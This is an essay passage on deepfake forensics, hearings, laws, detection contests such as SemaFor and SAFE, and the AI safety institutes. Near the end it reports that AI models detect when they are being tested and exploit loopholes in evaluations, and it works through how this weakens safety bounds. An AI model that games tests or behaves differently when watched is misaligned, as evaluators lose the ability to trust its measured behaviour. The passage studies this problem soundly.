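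Ovadya and Whittlestone treated publication as a set of choices about what to release, when, and to whom. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 changed the timing. A laboratory could also describe a voice-cloning method without supplying the trained model, or give the model only to people who build detectors. These choices take time and expertise, and a small laboratory could easily get them wrong. Ovadya and Whittlestone therefore proposed regular workshops at major conferences and institutions to help researchers follow careful release practices.

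Forensic and biometrics researchers, by contrast, customarily published attacks. Matsumoto and colleagues gave their recipe for gelatine fingers, Kirchner and Böhme explained how to hide the traces of resizing an image, and Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni described how to blend two faces into one passport photo. Security researchers commonly argue that defenders can't fix a weakness they don't know about, and the passport paper did lead to better tests and safer procedures. Criminals later used morphed passport photos too, but nobody has shown that they got the idea from the researchers, and the necessary software was free, so the case doesn't settle whether publishing the attack was a mistake. A release policy would have to decide cases like this, and Brundage and colleagues could have discussed this one.

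Secrecy works best before a tool has spread. Face-swapping software was already free to download by early 2018, so no laboratory could have withdrawn it.

### How the AI safety field chose its priorities

A fairly small group wrote the early AI safety documents, and studies of the field help explain their approach to forged media. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describes how the ideas of effective altruism (the effort to do as much good as possible with limited resources), existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. These ideas spread through career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

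The AI safety community wanted to do the most good and valued forecasts, so it tended to give priority to the largest dangers and to look ahead. The 2018 report reflects both habits. It has "forecasting" in its subtitle, cites a survey of when AI will outperform people, and ends by considering advanced systems that anyone could direct towards a goal of their choice. Brundage and colleagues looked to genetic engineering for lessons, because scientists had met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on limits to risky experiments. Since they treated forged video as one danger of a general-purpose technology, researchers who had spent years on forgery were less obvious people to ask.

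The field's separation from universities may also have mattered. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from some of academia's burdens but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. Academic reviewers from image forensics would probably have asked Brundage and colleagues about MediFor. Insularity is probably not the whole explanation, though, since Brundage and colleagues did find four forensic papers and sent a draft to experts outside their workshop. Some people argue that the field was right to leave forgery to specialists.

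Not all AI safety research came from this network. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the peer-reviewed literature and found much work on practical problems with current systems, such as making them robust to unusual or hostile inputs. They argued that AI safety belongs to a longer tradition of safety research, and their references include work on aviation and hospitals. That tradition is also mostly about systems that fail, whereas a voice-cloning program that fools a bank is working as its user intended.

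The network has lasted. The informal reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include five of the 2018 report's 26 authors (Brundage, Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helen Toner), as well as Whittlestone and two psychologists who study misinformation, Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek. Farid, Fridrich and Verdoliva are not among the informal reviewers, though the report had other contributors.

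## The 2019 Congressional hearing and the laws since

On 13 June 2019 the US House Intelligence Committee questioned four witnesses about deepfakes. The hearing was among the first in Congress to focus on the subject, according to Nealon (2019), in *UB AI expert to testify before Congress on deepfake videos*. The witnesses were David Doermann, who had set up DARPA's MediFor program and left it in 2018; Jack Clark, policy director of OpenAI, which had begun its staged release of GPT-2 four months earlier; Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland who had written a book on online harassment; and Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who studied foreign influence campaigns on social media.

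The House Intelligence Committee's hearing transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), begins with the chairman, Adam Schiff, imagining what might happen before the 2020 election. A hostile state might release a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, or a troll farm might flood social media with machine-written news. Schiff showed the members four portraits and asked which were real, and none were. But his most recent example was a video of Nancy Pelosi that had been slowed down without AI and viewed millions of times in 48 hours. YouTube had deleted it, while Facebook had labelled it false and limited its spread.

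### What the witnesses feared

In *Statement for the Record*, Doermann (2019) said that when MediFor began, he had lain awake at night fearing that an adversary might one day fabricate a whole event. Pictures from several angles, video that seemed to come from several devices, and written reports could together cause unrest or retaliation before anyone could refute them. Doermann told the committee that viewers of a suspicious video would need confirmation from other sources. A synthetic event would be worse than a single forged clip because it would supply false confirmation.

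In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) was more concerned with the falling cost of forgery. He attributed it to forgery's reliance on the same techniques as speech translation and medical research, which meant nobody could restrict the harmful uses without hindering the rest. He said AI was accelerating an old problem. He also thought that a society that learned to handle fake media would be "better positioned to respond to the challenge of other, future AI capabilities". None of the other witnesses treated deepfakes as practice for dealing with future AI. The idea is typical of the AI safety field, which tends to look ahead to more capable systems.

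*The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (Watts, 2019) identifies Russia and China as the main foreign attackers. Watts expected fake videos to provoke violence against US diplomats and soldiers, as false rumours on WhatsApp had provoked violence in India. But he thought the greatest threat might come from inside the United States, from companies, political groups and public relations firms with money to spend.

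Citron began with people whom forgers had already harmed. One was Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who reported on government corruption. In April 2018 people circulated a deepfake sex video of her, along with her home address and a message that she was available. Citron (2019) wrote in *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* that Ayyub received death and rape threats and could not write for weeks. Citron also described Noelle Martin, an Australian who was at school when someone began putting her face into pornographic images. The police told her nothing could be done.

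US law would probably not have helped Ayyub much either. Representative Denny Heck asked whether the person who made the video would have committed a crime in the United States. Citron replied that the closest offence was cyberstalking, which requires repeated acts by the same person. Ayyub's attackers had acted as a mob, with one posting a screenshot, another her address and another the message.

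Neither Doermann's nor Clark's written statement mentioned sexual deepfakes, although the word "deepfake" had originated with pornographic videos 18 months earlier. The committee had asked about national security, which partly explains the omission. By November 2023 Doermann's emphasis had changed. The University at Buffalo's *UB AI expert David Doermann testifies before Congress on threat of deepfakes* (2023) quotes him telling Congress about non-consensual pornography, bullying and harassment before he turned to national security.

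### Could anyone detect a deepfake?

Doermann was the most confident witness about detection. He told the committee that existing tools could reliably identify fakes made with particular software, because forgers had concentrated on fooling the eye and had not tried to hide the traces in the file. He said he could tell "with high confidence" whether a single video was fake, in 15 or 20 minutes with the right hardware. It was difficult to do this for everything people posted. He also expected forgers to start hiding their traces and warned that heavy compression could destroy the evidence.

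In NIST's 2018 tests, the best MediFor detector did little better than guessing on altered videos. Doermann may have been thinking of an expert who uses several tools and searches for the original footage, or only of face swaps made with well-known software. Either would make his estimate more plausible, but the members of Congress had no way of knowing this, and no witness gave them an error rate.

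Clark's answer to the question of how well existing systems could tell real media from fake was "we don't know!" He wanted the government to convene researchers and develop standard measurements. Part of this already existed, since NIST had been testing MediFor's detectors every year since 2017. Clark knew of MediFor and asked Congress to consider giving it more money, but he did not mention its tests. Those tests measured detectors, while Clark also wanted officials to use published papers and code to track how quickly the generators were improving, so that they could anticipate new kinds of forgery.

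Clark also raised the theoretical problem that generative adversarial networks train against a detector, so a better detector can produce a better forger. He thought researchers should find out whether detectors could ever have a lasting advantage.

Citron thought platforms could not filter out deepfakes automatically and doubted they ever would. Even a perfect detector would do little for a woman whose employer searches for her name and finds a fake sex video that the website refuses to remove. Watts left the technical question to the other witnesses.

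### Records of origin, publication and removal

Clark and Watts both wanted a way to show where a file came from. Watts proposed digital signatures giving the date, time and place of a recording. Clark suggested that editing programs could export a log of every change, like the journals that MediFor's editors kept for testing, and that platforms could label other files as of unknown origin. Doermann preferred to avoid the word "authentication", because almost everything online has been cropped, compressed or adjusted. He wanted a report on what had changed, since adding a flower to a picture matters much less than replacing someone's face.

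The forensic and AI accounts differed most over publication. Representative Chris Stewart asked whether the algorithms that create deepfakes should be open source. Doermann said they should, because adversaries would learn the techniques anyway and defenders needed the tools. He seems to have been thinking mainly of detection, since his example was MediFor's openness. Clark described OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and recommended that other researchers consider similar limits.

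The sharpest dispute was over the Pelosi video. Citron thought Facebook should have removed it, because it misrepresented what a real person had done and was not satire. Watts opposed removing everything synthetic, citing a satirical article with doctored pictures of Joe Biden washing his car at the White House. Representative Jim Himes found Citron's answer one of the more frightening things he had heard that morning, since politicians "richly deserve being satirized". But Citron also wanted to protect satire, and she supported Facebook's decision to keep an artists' deepfake in which Mark Zuckerberg boasts of controlling the future.

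Citron's main proposal concerned Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. She wanted Congress to limit this protection to sites with reasonable practices for handling harmful content. Representative Devin Nunes objected that everything would depend on the meaning of "reasonable". Citron replied that courts decide such questions in every negligence case. Doermann and Clark both doubted that the government could make platforms behave like publishers, and Clark expected people to move to new platforms to escape the rules.

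All four witnesses supported labels and public education. Watts also wanted platforms to send posts to human reviewers as soon as they began to spread unusually fast, and he wanted the government to punish foreign forgers with sanctions and cyberattacks. Clark wrote that people would have to distrust digital media unless it came with some sign of authenticity. Citron had already published an argument about how that advice could go wrong.

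### The liar's dividend

In July 2018, almost a year before the hearing, *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018) broadly surveyed the harms of deepfakes and possible remedies. Its central example was a real case from that year. Emma González, who had survived a school shooting in Florida, tore up a shooting target in a magazine's video, and someone altered a picture from the video to show her tearing up the US Constitution. Fact-checkers exposed the forgery quickly because the original was easy to find, but many people believed it anyway. Chesney and Citron expected later fakes to lack an original for comparison.

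Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get when they can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. They argued that it grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because people who know that video can be faked have a reason to doubt genuine recordings. Public education, which all four witnesses recommended, can therefore help liars.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people believe that 100 of 1,000 officials take bribes, that genuine footage comes out for 20 of them, and that forgers have made a convincing fake of only one of the 900 honest officials. People will then expect 20 of every 21 bribery videos to be genuine, and an official caught on film will find it hard to deny the bribe. If people learn how easy deepfakes are to make and decide that forgers have targeted one honest official in 50, they will expect 18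 fakes, so only 20 of 38 videos would be genuine. A guilty official's denial is now almost as believable as the video, even if forgers have made no more fakes than before.

The viewers in this example reason correctly from what they believe. Citron told the committee that public education should include warnings about the liar's dividend, but such a warning would help these viewers only if it gave them a more accurate idea of how rare fakes are. Evidence about the particular video would help them more. Records of origin are attractive for this reason, though they would also lead viewers to suspect genuine recordings that lack one.

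Citron's evidence for the effect was mixed. She gave the committee the example of President Trump disowning the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he had boasted about grabbing women. She was more cautious in her written testimony, suggesting that people might have believed his denial if they had known more about deepfakes. Clark cited Gabon, where suspicion about a video released by the government preceded an attempted coup.

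The worry was older than the term, since the US government had raised it in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. But a criminal trial has rules of evidence, experts and a jury that hears both sides. Chesney and Citron were describing public opinion, where a politician needs only to create enough doubt among supporters who already want to believe the denial.

*Deep Fakes* was pessimistic about technical solutions. It quoted Hany Farid's view that forensic technology that could conclusively tell a real video from a fake was decades away, and reported that DARPA's own project manager was sceptical about detection. Chesney and Citron also foresaw companies selling "alibi" services that continuously record customers' lives to help them disprove forgeries. They warned that these services might seriously damage privacy.

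They opposed a general ban on deepfakes because it would also cover art, teaching and parody, might let officials prosecute their critics, and would probably be unconstitutional. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court had held that a statement does not lose free speech protection merely because it is false. The justices agreed that the government could punish some harmful falsehoods, so narrower laws against fraud, defamation or harmful impersonation could survive.

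Westling (2019) was less worried, arguing in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes* that society had adapted to photo editing and would adapt again. The paper was a statement for the hearing's record from the R Street Institute, a think tank.

### Reports, a prize and a research law

WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019) summarises the deepfake laws that several US states passed that year. Virginia made it a crime to distribute fake sexual images of someone without consent, punishable by up to a year in jail. Texas banned deepfake videos meant to influence an election if they appeared within 30 days of the vote. California allowed victims of sexual deepfakes to sue, and allowed candidates to sue over some election videos. The state laws aimed to punish or deter people who made or distributed deepfakes,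 whereas Congress at first funded the gathering of information.

President Trump signed the first federal provisions on deepfakes in December 2019, in the annual defence authorisation act. They required the Director of National Intelligence to report within 180 days on how foreign governments were using or might use "machine-manipulated media" and machine-written text. Under the law, published in the U.S. Code as *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* (2019), the report had to cover China and Russia in particular. It also had to assess how quickly and confidently the intelligence agencies could identify a fake, which was close to the measurement Clark had wanted. The director had to alert the intelligence committees whenever there was credible evidence that a foreign entity was aiming deepfakes at US elections and officials could trace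 the attempt to its source.

The law required reporting only to the committees. The main report had to be unclassified, but nobody had to publish it, and the public cannot tell how many alerts were sent. In December 2022 Congress dropped the requirement for annual updates but kept the requirement for alerts, according to the current U.S. Code.

The same act authorised up to $5 million in prizes for software that detects manipulated media, five times what Facebook offered in its Deepfake Detection Challenge. Federal News Network reported that the money was for IARPA, the intelligence research agency. But researchers came to compare video detectors using tests from Facebook and universities, and tests that NIST had run for DARPA.

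Forensic researchers had a clearer way to influence the next law, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks (IOGAN) Act. In September 2019 Farid testified at a House Science Committee hearing on online impostors, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *CEP Senior Adviser Dr. Hany Farid Testifies* (2019). That committee also handled the House version of the bill, and the president signed the final act in December 2020.

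The US *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020) directs the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, to support work on forensic tools, watermarks, and how people respond to manipulated media. It also requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support research on measurements and standards. Although the act's title names only generative adversarial networks, Congress recorded that other techniques would probably produce convincing deepfakes too, as diffusion models later did.

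The IOGAN Act gave the two agencies goals but no dedicated budget. MeriTalk reported an official estimate that it would cost $6 million between 2020 and 2025, or about $1 million a year. The agencies' heads also had to report within a year on whether they could work with companies on detection. It is hard to credit the act with much of what NIST did afterwards. NIST had already begun turning MediFor's tests into OpenMFC when the act passed, and it wrote its 2024 report on synthetic content because of a 2023 executive order, according to NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*. The act probably gave existing work a firmer legal basis.

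### Labels in China and Europe, removal in the United States

Later laws placed duties on companies and the people who use their tools:

| Law | Start | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| China's deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | labels, identity checks, consent |
| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | visible labels and hidden marks, with detection as a backup |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | labels and machine-readable marks |
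| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | May 2025 for crimes, May 2026 for platforms | criminal penalties and removal |

China's provisions cover services that generate or alter text, images, audio or video. Providers must verify users' identities and label content that could mislead the public. If a tool edits a person's face or voice, the provider must prompt the user to get that person's consent. This could protect someone like Ayyub on services that obey the rule. The identity checks also make it easier for the authorities to trace a critic who makes a political parody, a danger Chesney and Citron had seen in a general ban.

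The 2025 measures require visible labels and marks in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for those marks and tell users when a post is or may be synthetic. If the marks are missing but a platform finds other signs of generation, it must label the post as suspected synthetic content. The rules combine the labels that Clark and Watts recommended with a limited role for forensic detection.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make generators to mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. People and organisations that use the generators must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, although a less intrusive notice is enough for an evidently artistic or satirical work. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving makers of generators already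 on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act draws more on ideas about provenance than on forensic researchers' tests. A mark added by a cooperative company is much easier to find than the accidental traces of an unknown generator, but a forger can use software that adds no mark or try to remove one. Labels are also meant to prevent deception, but a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

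The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including synthetic ones, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. A synthetic image counts if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from a real one, a test similar to the one Congress used for computer-made child abuse images in 2003. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

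This is closest to Citron's approach, though she had proposed judging a platform's practices as a whole instead of setting a deadline for each request. The victim knows that the image is false or private, so the platform does not need a deepfake detector. It still has to find copies, which software can do by comparing uploads with a known image. Farid had pioneered one such program, PhotoDNA, to block images of child abuse.

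Platforms can remove a forged picture even when nobody can identify the forger. Citron had listed the difficulty of identifying forgers among the main obstacles to lawsuits and prosecutions. But someone can file a false request against a lawful picture, and a platform that has 48 hours to decide may find it safer to delete it. The Take It Down Act limits this danger by covering only intimate images. If someone posted the slowed Pelosi video today, the act would not require a platform to remove it, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act would not require a label, because no AI system altered the footage.

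## Testing before release: StyleGAN3 and the AI safety institutes

Most tests of deepfake detectors use fakes from generators that are already public, so forgers have had the software for at least as long as the testers. In 2021 the chipmaker NVIDIA, working with DARPA, gave forensic researchers pictures from a new generator, StyleGAN3, and released the generator only after the researchers had tried their detectors on them. AI safety organisations later came to rely on testing before release too, but they test whether the AI model itself is dangerous.

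### SemaFor

The StyleGAN3 experiment was part of Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), which DARPA ran from 2020 to September 2024 as the successor to MediFor. According to the program summary, DARPA's *SemaFor*, generators learned purely from data and so tended to make semantic errors, such as mismatched earrings in a portrait. A forger would have to get every such detail right, because a defender would need to find only one or a few errors.

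This overstates the defender's advantage, because genuine pictures contain oddities too, such as mismatched earrings. Each extra check would also add false alarms, as with MediFor's combined detectors.

DARPA wanted software for detection (whether an item was faked), attribution (whether it came from its supposed source) and characterisation (whether it was made for a malicious purpose). When DARPA (2021) announced the research teams, it gave the example of a news article about a protest, with photographs and a video. An analyst would want to know whether the pictures matched the stated location and whether the text fitted the mood of the crowd. Teams led by Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley wrote the algorithms, and Lockheed Martin worked on assembling their evidence for analysts. Five other teams studied what forgers might do next.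 One of them, NVIDIA, supplied generators.

Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) explain in *Securing the Future of GenAI* that attribution matters to a government because its legal powers to respond to a forgery can depend on who made it. Their co-author Matt Turek had managed both MediFor and SemaFor. Attribution can mean identifying the person or organisation behind a picture, or only the generator that produced it. Thousands of people may use the same generator, so knowing which one was used seldom reveals who the forger is.

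Characterisation is harder to test because a satirist and a propagandist could post the same doctored video, and the file alone would not reveal their intent. Testers know the intent behind forgeries they commissioned, but analysts can rarely confirm it for forgeries found online. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* warned that opaque attribution software could mistakenly flag legitimate material or help someone justify censorship.

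Outsiders can't easily judge how well most of this software worked. Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, write that SemaFor's evaluations were open only to its own teams. The StyleGAN3 experiment is more informative because NVIDIA and several teams published their results.

### The StyleGAN3 experiment

The experiment imitated an opponent who had secretly built a new kind of generator. According to *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation* (Luebke, 2021), NVIDIA had developed StyleGAN3 with 70,000 public photographs. It gave the forensic teams another 27,000 from the same collection that it had never released, along with pictures that StyleGAN3 had generated. Using closely related real and fake pictures made the test fairer, because a detector could not succeed merely by noticing that they came from different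 websites, as Lyu and Farid's program may have done in 2005.

Teams could train on anything except StyleGAN3's output and the genuine pictures in the test. A detector from the Italian university Politecnico di Milano reached an AUC of 0.999, and another called GAN-Scanner was up to 95% accurate. NVIDIA waited for the detectors and released StyleGAN3 on the day they became available. OpenAI had also published a detector alongside the largest version of GPT-2, but had built it in-house, whereas NVIDIA relied on outsiders. Those outsiders could not have trained on leaked pictures because the generator was not yet public.

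*Detecting GAN-generated Images by Orthogonal Training of Multiple CNNs* (2022), by Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues in Milan, describes a detector made of five neural networks, each trained on different pictures so that it would learn different traces. Each network examined many small squares of a picture and judged the whole picture fake if even one square looked fake. The researchers chose this rule because they reasoned that they could collect plenty of genuine photographs but never samples from every future generator. The detector averaged the five networks' scores to produce its final score.

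The test used photographs of people, photographs of animals, and faces from works of art, with StyleGAN3's imitations of each. These are the AUCs for some of its parts:

| Network's training pictures | Animal faces | Human faces | Human faces, resized and compressed | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds, edited and then cropped | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| All three kinds, cropped and then edited | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
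| Animals, no compression | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.422 | 0.809 |
| Animals and art, no compression | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.843 | 0.946 |
| Photographs of people | 0.602 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.968 |
| Average of all five networks | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The network trained on uncompressed animal pictures separated StyleGAN3's human faces from real ones almost perfectly. After resizing and compression, its AUC on such faces was 0.422, worse than guessing. The network trained only on photographs of people did little better than guessing on animals. Averaging hid both failures because the other networks did well where these two did badly. The team trained some of those other networks on about 116,000 genuine pictures from the same three collections as the test. An analyst with a picture from an unknown source would not have that advantage.

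SemaFor's most prominent public result made little use of semantic analysis. The Milan networks examined squares of 128 by 128 pixels, usually too small to show whether two earrings match. They relied on statistical traces, although DARPA had started SemaFor because it believed methods based on such traces were quickly becoming insufficient.

### The limits of one cooperative release

StyleGAN3 was new, but forensic researchers knew its family of generators well. The Milan team trained detectors on fakes from its predecessor, StyleGAN2. Diffusion models, which work differently, soon replaced GANs in most image generators, and the experiment could not show how well the detectors would work after such a change.

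Success also depended on the detector. Kitware's *generated image detection* reports an AUC of 0.92 for the team's program on the same generator. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) tested detectors on StyleGAN3 and many other generators. One widely used detector recognised 99.3% of the real pictures but caught only 9.1% of StyleGAN3's fakes, compared with 95.3% of those from an older generator. Another caught 98.2% of StyleGAN3's fakes but flagged 32% of the real pictures as fake.

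Detectors also lose accuracy at different rates as new generators appear. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) grouped generators by release date and tested detectors on each group. One detector's AUC was 99.18% on generators from 2022 or earlier but 78.78% on those from 2026, while the paper's own method fell from 99.30% to 92.39%. A good result on one generator in 2021 is therefore weak evidence of which detectors will work on later ones.

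NVIDIA also cooperated willingly. A hostile developer would not share its images, and could test each new version of its generator against public detectors until one evaded them. StyleGAN3's release gave forgers detectors they could use for this. The experiment showed that some detectors could recognise images from one unfamiliar generator that nobody had tried to disguise. This was a real achievement, and a cooperative developer could repeat the experiment with every release, but it did not test the detectors against someone determined to evade them.

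### After SemaFor

In March 2024, as SemaFor neared its end, DARPA started an open-source catalogue of its tools and a series of public contests called AI FORCE, according to DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024). On its AI FORCE website, DARPA planned four weeks for each task. In the first, entrants had to separate AI-generated pictures from genuine ones, including genuine ones that someone had edited without AI. MediFor had counted ordinary edits as manipulation, so its scores were of little use in judging whether detectors could do this. In another task, entrants had to identify the base model that had made a picture. Later tasks covered attributing talking-head videos and detecting synthetic speech.

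In March 2025 DARPA handed AI FORCE to the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) said DSRI would run the contests, announce results and award research grants at academic conferences. DARPA also gave Aptima, which had led testing and evaluation for SemaFor, a contract to turn the research into products. Biometric Update suggested that newsrooms, social media companies and election officials might use them.

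The AI FORCE website describes its tasks but lists no scores. The most recent results come from contests that DSRI runs under another name, SAFE. Entrants submit a program, which the organisers run without internet access on data the entrants never see. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows results for only some of the sources, without naming them. These rules are stricter than those of NIST's open contest, OpenMFC, which kept using a test after publishing its answers.

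In the SAFE speech contest, 12 teams made more than 700 submissions. The test used 13 speech generators and 21 kinds of genuine recording, including podcasts, Japanese shortwave radio and old cassettes. The organisers scored entries by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of fake and genuine items correctly identified, so guessing gives 0.5. They chose the material so that two detectors from SemaFor would score 0.83. A Milan team scored highest, at 0.87, and the rest of the top five scored between 0.67 and 0.77. SemaFor's audio detectors were thus still competitive after the program closed.

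The Milan team caught 79% of the fakes when they were unaltered, 67% after the organisers had compressed or otherwise processed them, and 39% after the organisers had tried to disguise them by adding car noise or echo, or by re-recording them through a loudspeaker. In the two harder tasks, the organisers altered only the fakes. This would have inflated the score of any detector that treated processing as a sign of forgery, so results in practice could be worse still.

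The SAFE video contest avoided this flaw by processing both real and fake videos. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues reported in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) that a University of Naples team won with an AUC of 0.93 on untouched videos from 13 generators and 0.82 on processed ones. A South Korean team reached 0.88 on the untouched videos after training on the output of a single generator. These results are better evidence of generalisation than the StyleGAN3 experiment, because 13 generators differ more than two versions of one. But the leading teams averaged 0.94 on the six generators whose scores they could see during the contest, and 0.84 on the seven whose scores they could not.

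Filming a screen that was playing the video cut the Naples team's AUC to 0.66. Columbia University researchers had photographed renderings off a screen for their dataset in 2005. The organisers were surprised that refilming mainly increased false alarms, because detectors scored genuine videos filmed off a screen as more synthetic. No detector could work with a false alarm rate below 1%, which rules out using them to scan the internet. The SAFE contest on edited images ended in March 2026, and Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026) reported another win for the Milan group.

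Aptima employees helped organise the speech and video contests. Keeping the test data secret can't remove an organiser's interest in the outcome. If Aptima brings detectors to market, a body with no stake in their sales should test them.

### The 2023 executive order and the institutes

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered both forged media and the dangers of advanced models. It told the Commerce Department to write guidance on watermarking AI-generated content and authenticating official content. It also set up a way for the government to monitor the development of advanced models and directed resources towards testing their abilities, especially any that might help with cyberattacks or nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

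Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes at about this time to test advanced models and study their risks. The US institute was part of NIST, which had been testing forensic software for years. In an October 2024 call for research, NIST (2024) asked for work on synthetic content as part of "advancing AI safety". A month later the institute published the final version of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4). Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report* traces the NIST report's broad definition of synthetic content to the executive order. The NIST report described voluntary measures against AI-generated child abuse images, impersonation and fraud, and focused mainly on ways to show where content came from.

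 The release coincided with the first meeting, in San Francisco, of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members were nine countries and the European Union. The meeting's three main subjects were synthetic content, testing models, and risk assessment. According to NIST's fact sheet on the meeting, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content:

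| Funder | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million | safe AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | scholarship on the network's research agenda |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | detecting, preventing and mitigating the risks |
| Australia | about $1.4 million a year | identifying and mitigating the risks |
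| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropists | $1 million | safeguards in AI models |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | the research agenda |

The total is about $11.3 million, counting only one year of the Korean and Australian money. That is less than three times the $4.4 million that a single MediFor team received, and part of the American share was for other AI work.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* covers abuse images, fraud and the loss of public trust. It proposes research on safeguards that stop models producing harmful content, ways to evaluate watermarks and other records of origin, the spread and effects of synthetic content, and new techniques, including better detection. According to the agenda, detectors and records of origin lack systematic and realistic tests. It also suggests combining evidence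 from different media to attribute fakes, which SemaFor had worked on for four years. The institutes had arrived at many of the same questions as the forensic researchers, but put more weight on marking content and stopping models from producing harmful content.

### What lasted

Much of the American part of this work did not last. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025 and closed USAID later that year, so the agency probably spent little of its $3.8 million on synthetic content. Nine members of the network support the published research agenda, but the United States, which chaired the founding meeting, does not. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Department named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the center would focus on.

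Britain's institute had become the AI Security Institute that February. Synthetic media stayed within its remit, because the government gave it a new criminal misuse team whose work would cover AI-generated images of child abuse. The Korean and Australian pledges ran for several years and did not depend on the US government.

In the United States, the work continued mostly outside the renamed institute. According to its evaluation plan, NIST ran a pilot contest in 2025 in which some teams generated images and others tried to detect them. NIST also kept testing face morph detectors, and DSRI took over the contests that DARPA had started. All of this continued the forensic tradition. The work that depended on the executive order was less secure, because a new president could cancel the order.

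Synthetic media had never been central to the institutes' own testing, even before the renamings. The institutes treated it as a subject for research and guidance. In their first joint test, American, British and Singaporean experts examined Meta's Llama 3.1 on general academic knowledge, false answers and performance in several languages. A US taskforce set up at the same time to test models listed nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks among its priorities, but not forged media.

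### Scoring a defence and probing a model

In a forensic test, the organisers know which items are fake, so they can count a detector's mistakes. The detector gives a file the same score in a contest as it would in a newsroom. However, the organisers have to imitate the forgers it would face, and they may do so badly.

AI safety testers usually begin with a model's dangerous abilities. They might ask it questions about making a pathogen or give it a computer system to break into, then compare its performance with a threshold the developer has set. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score is harder to interpret because a better prompt or more time might have raised it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices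 who wanted to make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks that year, but most of these measures were voluntary.

Testing how a model will behave is harder still, since the model may detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that this had become more common, and that models also exploited loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

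If testers put a model through 300 invented situations and it misbehaves in none, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 1% of the time, provided the situations are representative. But if the model recognises 240 of the situations as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 60 count as evidence, and the limit rises to about 5%. If the testers don't know how many situations the model recognised, they can't calculate a limit. Forensic contests have no equivalent problem, though a forger who studies published detectors poses a similar one.

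### What each could borrow

AI safety researchers could make more use of sequestered tests. In the SAFE contests, teams handed over their programs, and the organisers kept both the programs and the data offline. Developers of leading AI models are unlikely to hand them over, because the trained model is their most valuable asset. Outsiders therefore usually send questions to the company's own computers, where the company could record them and train on them later. A secure computer that neither side controls alone could reduce the need for one side to trust the other, but it would need funding and agreed rules.

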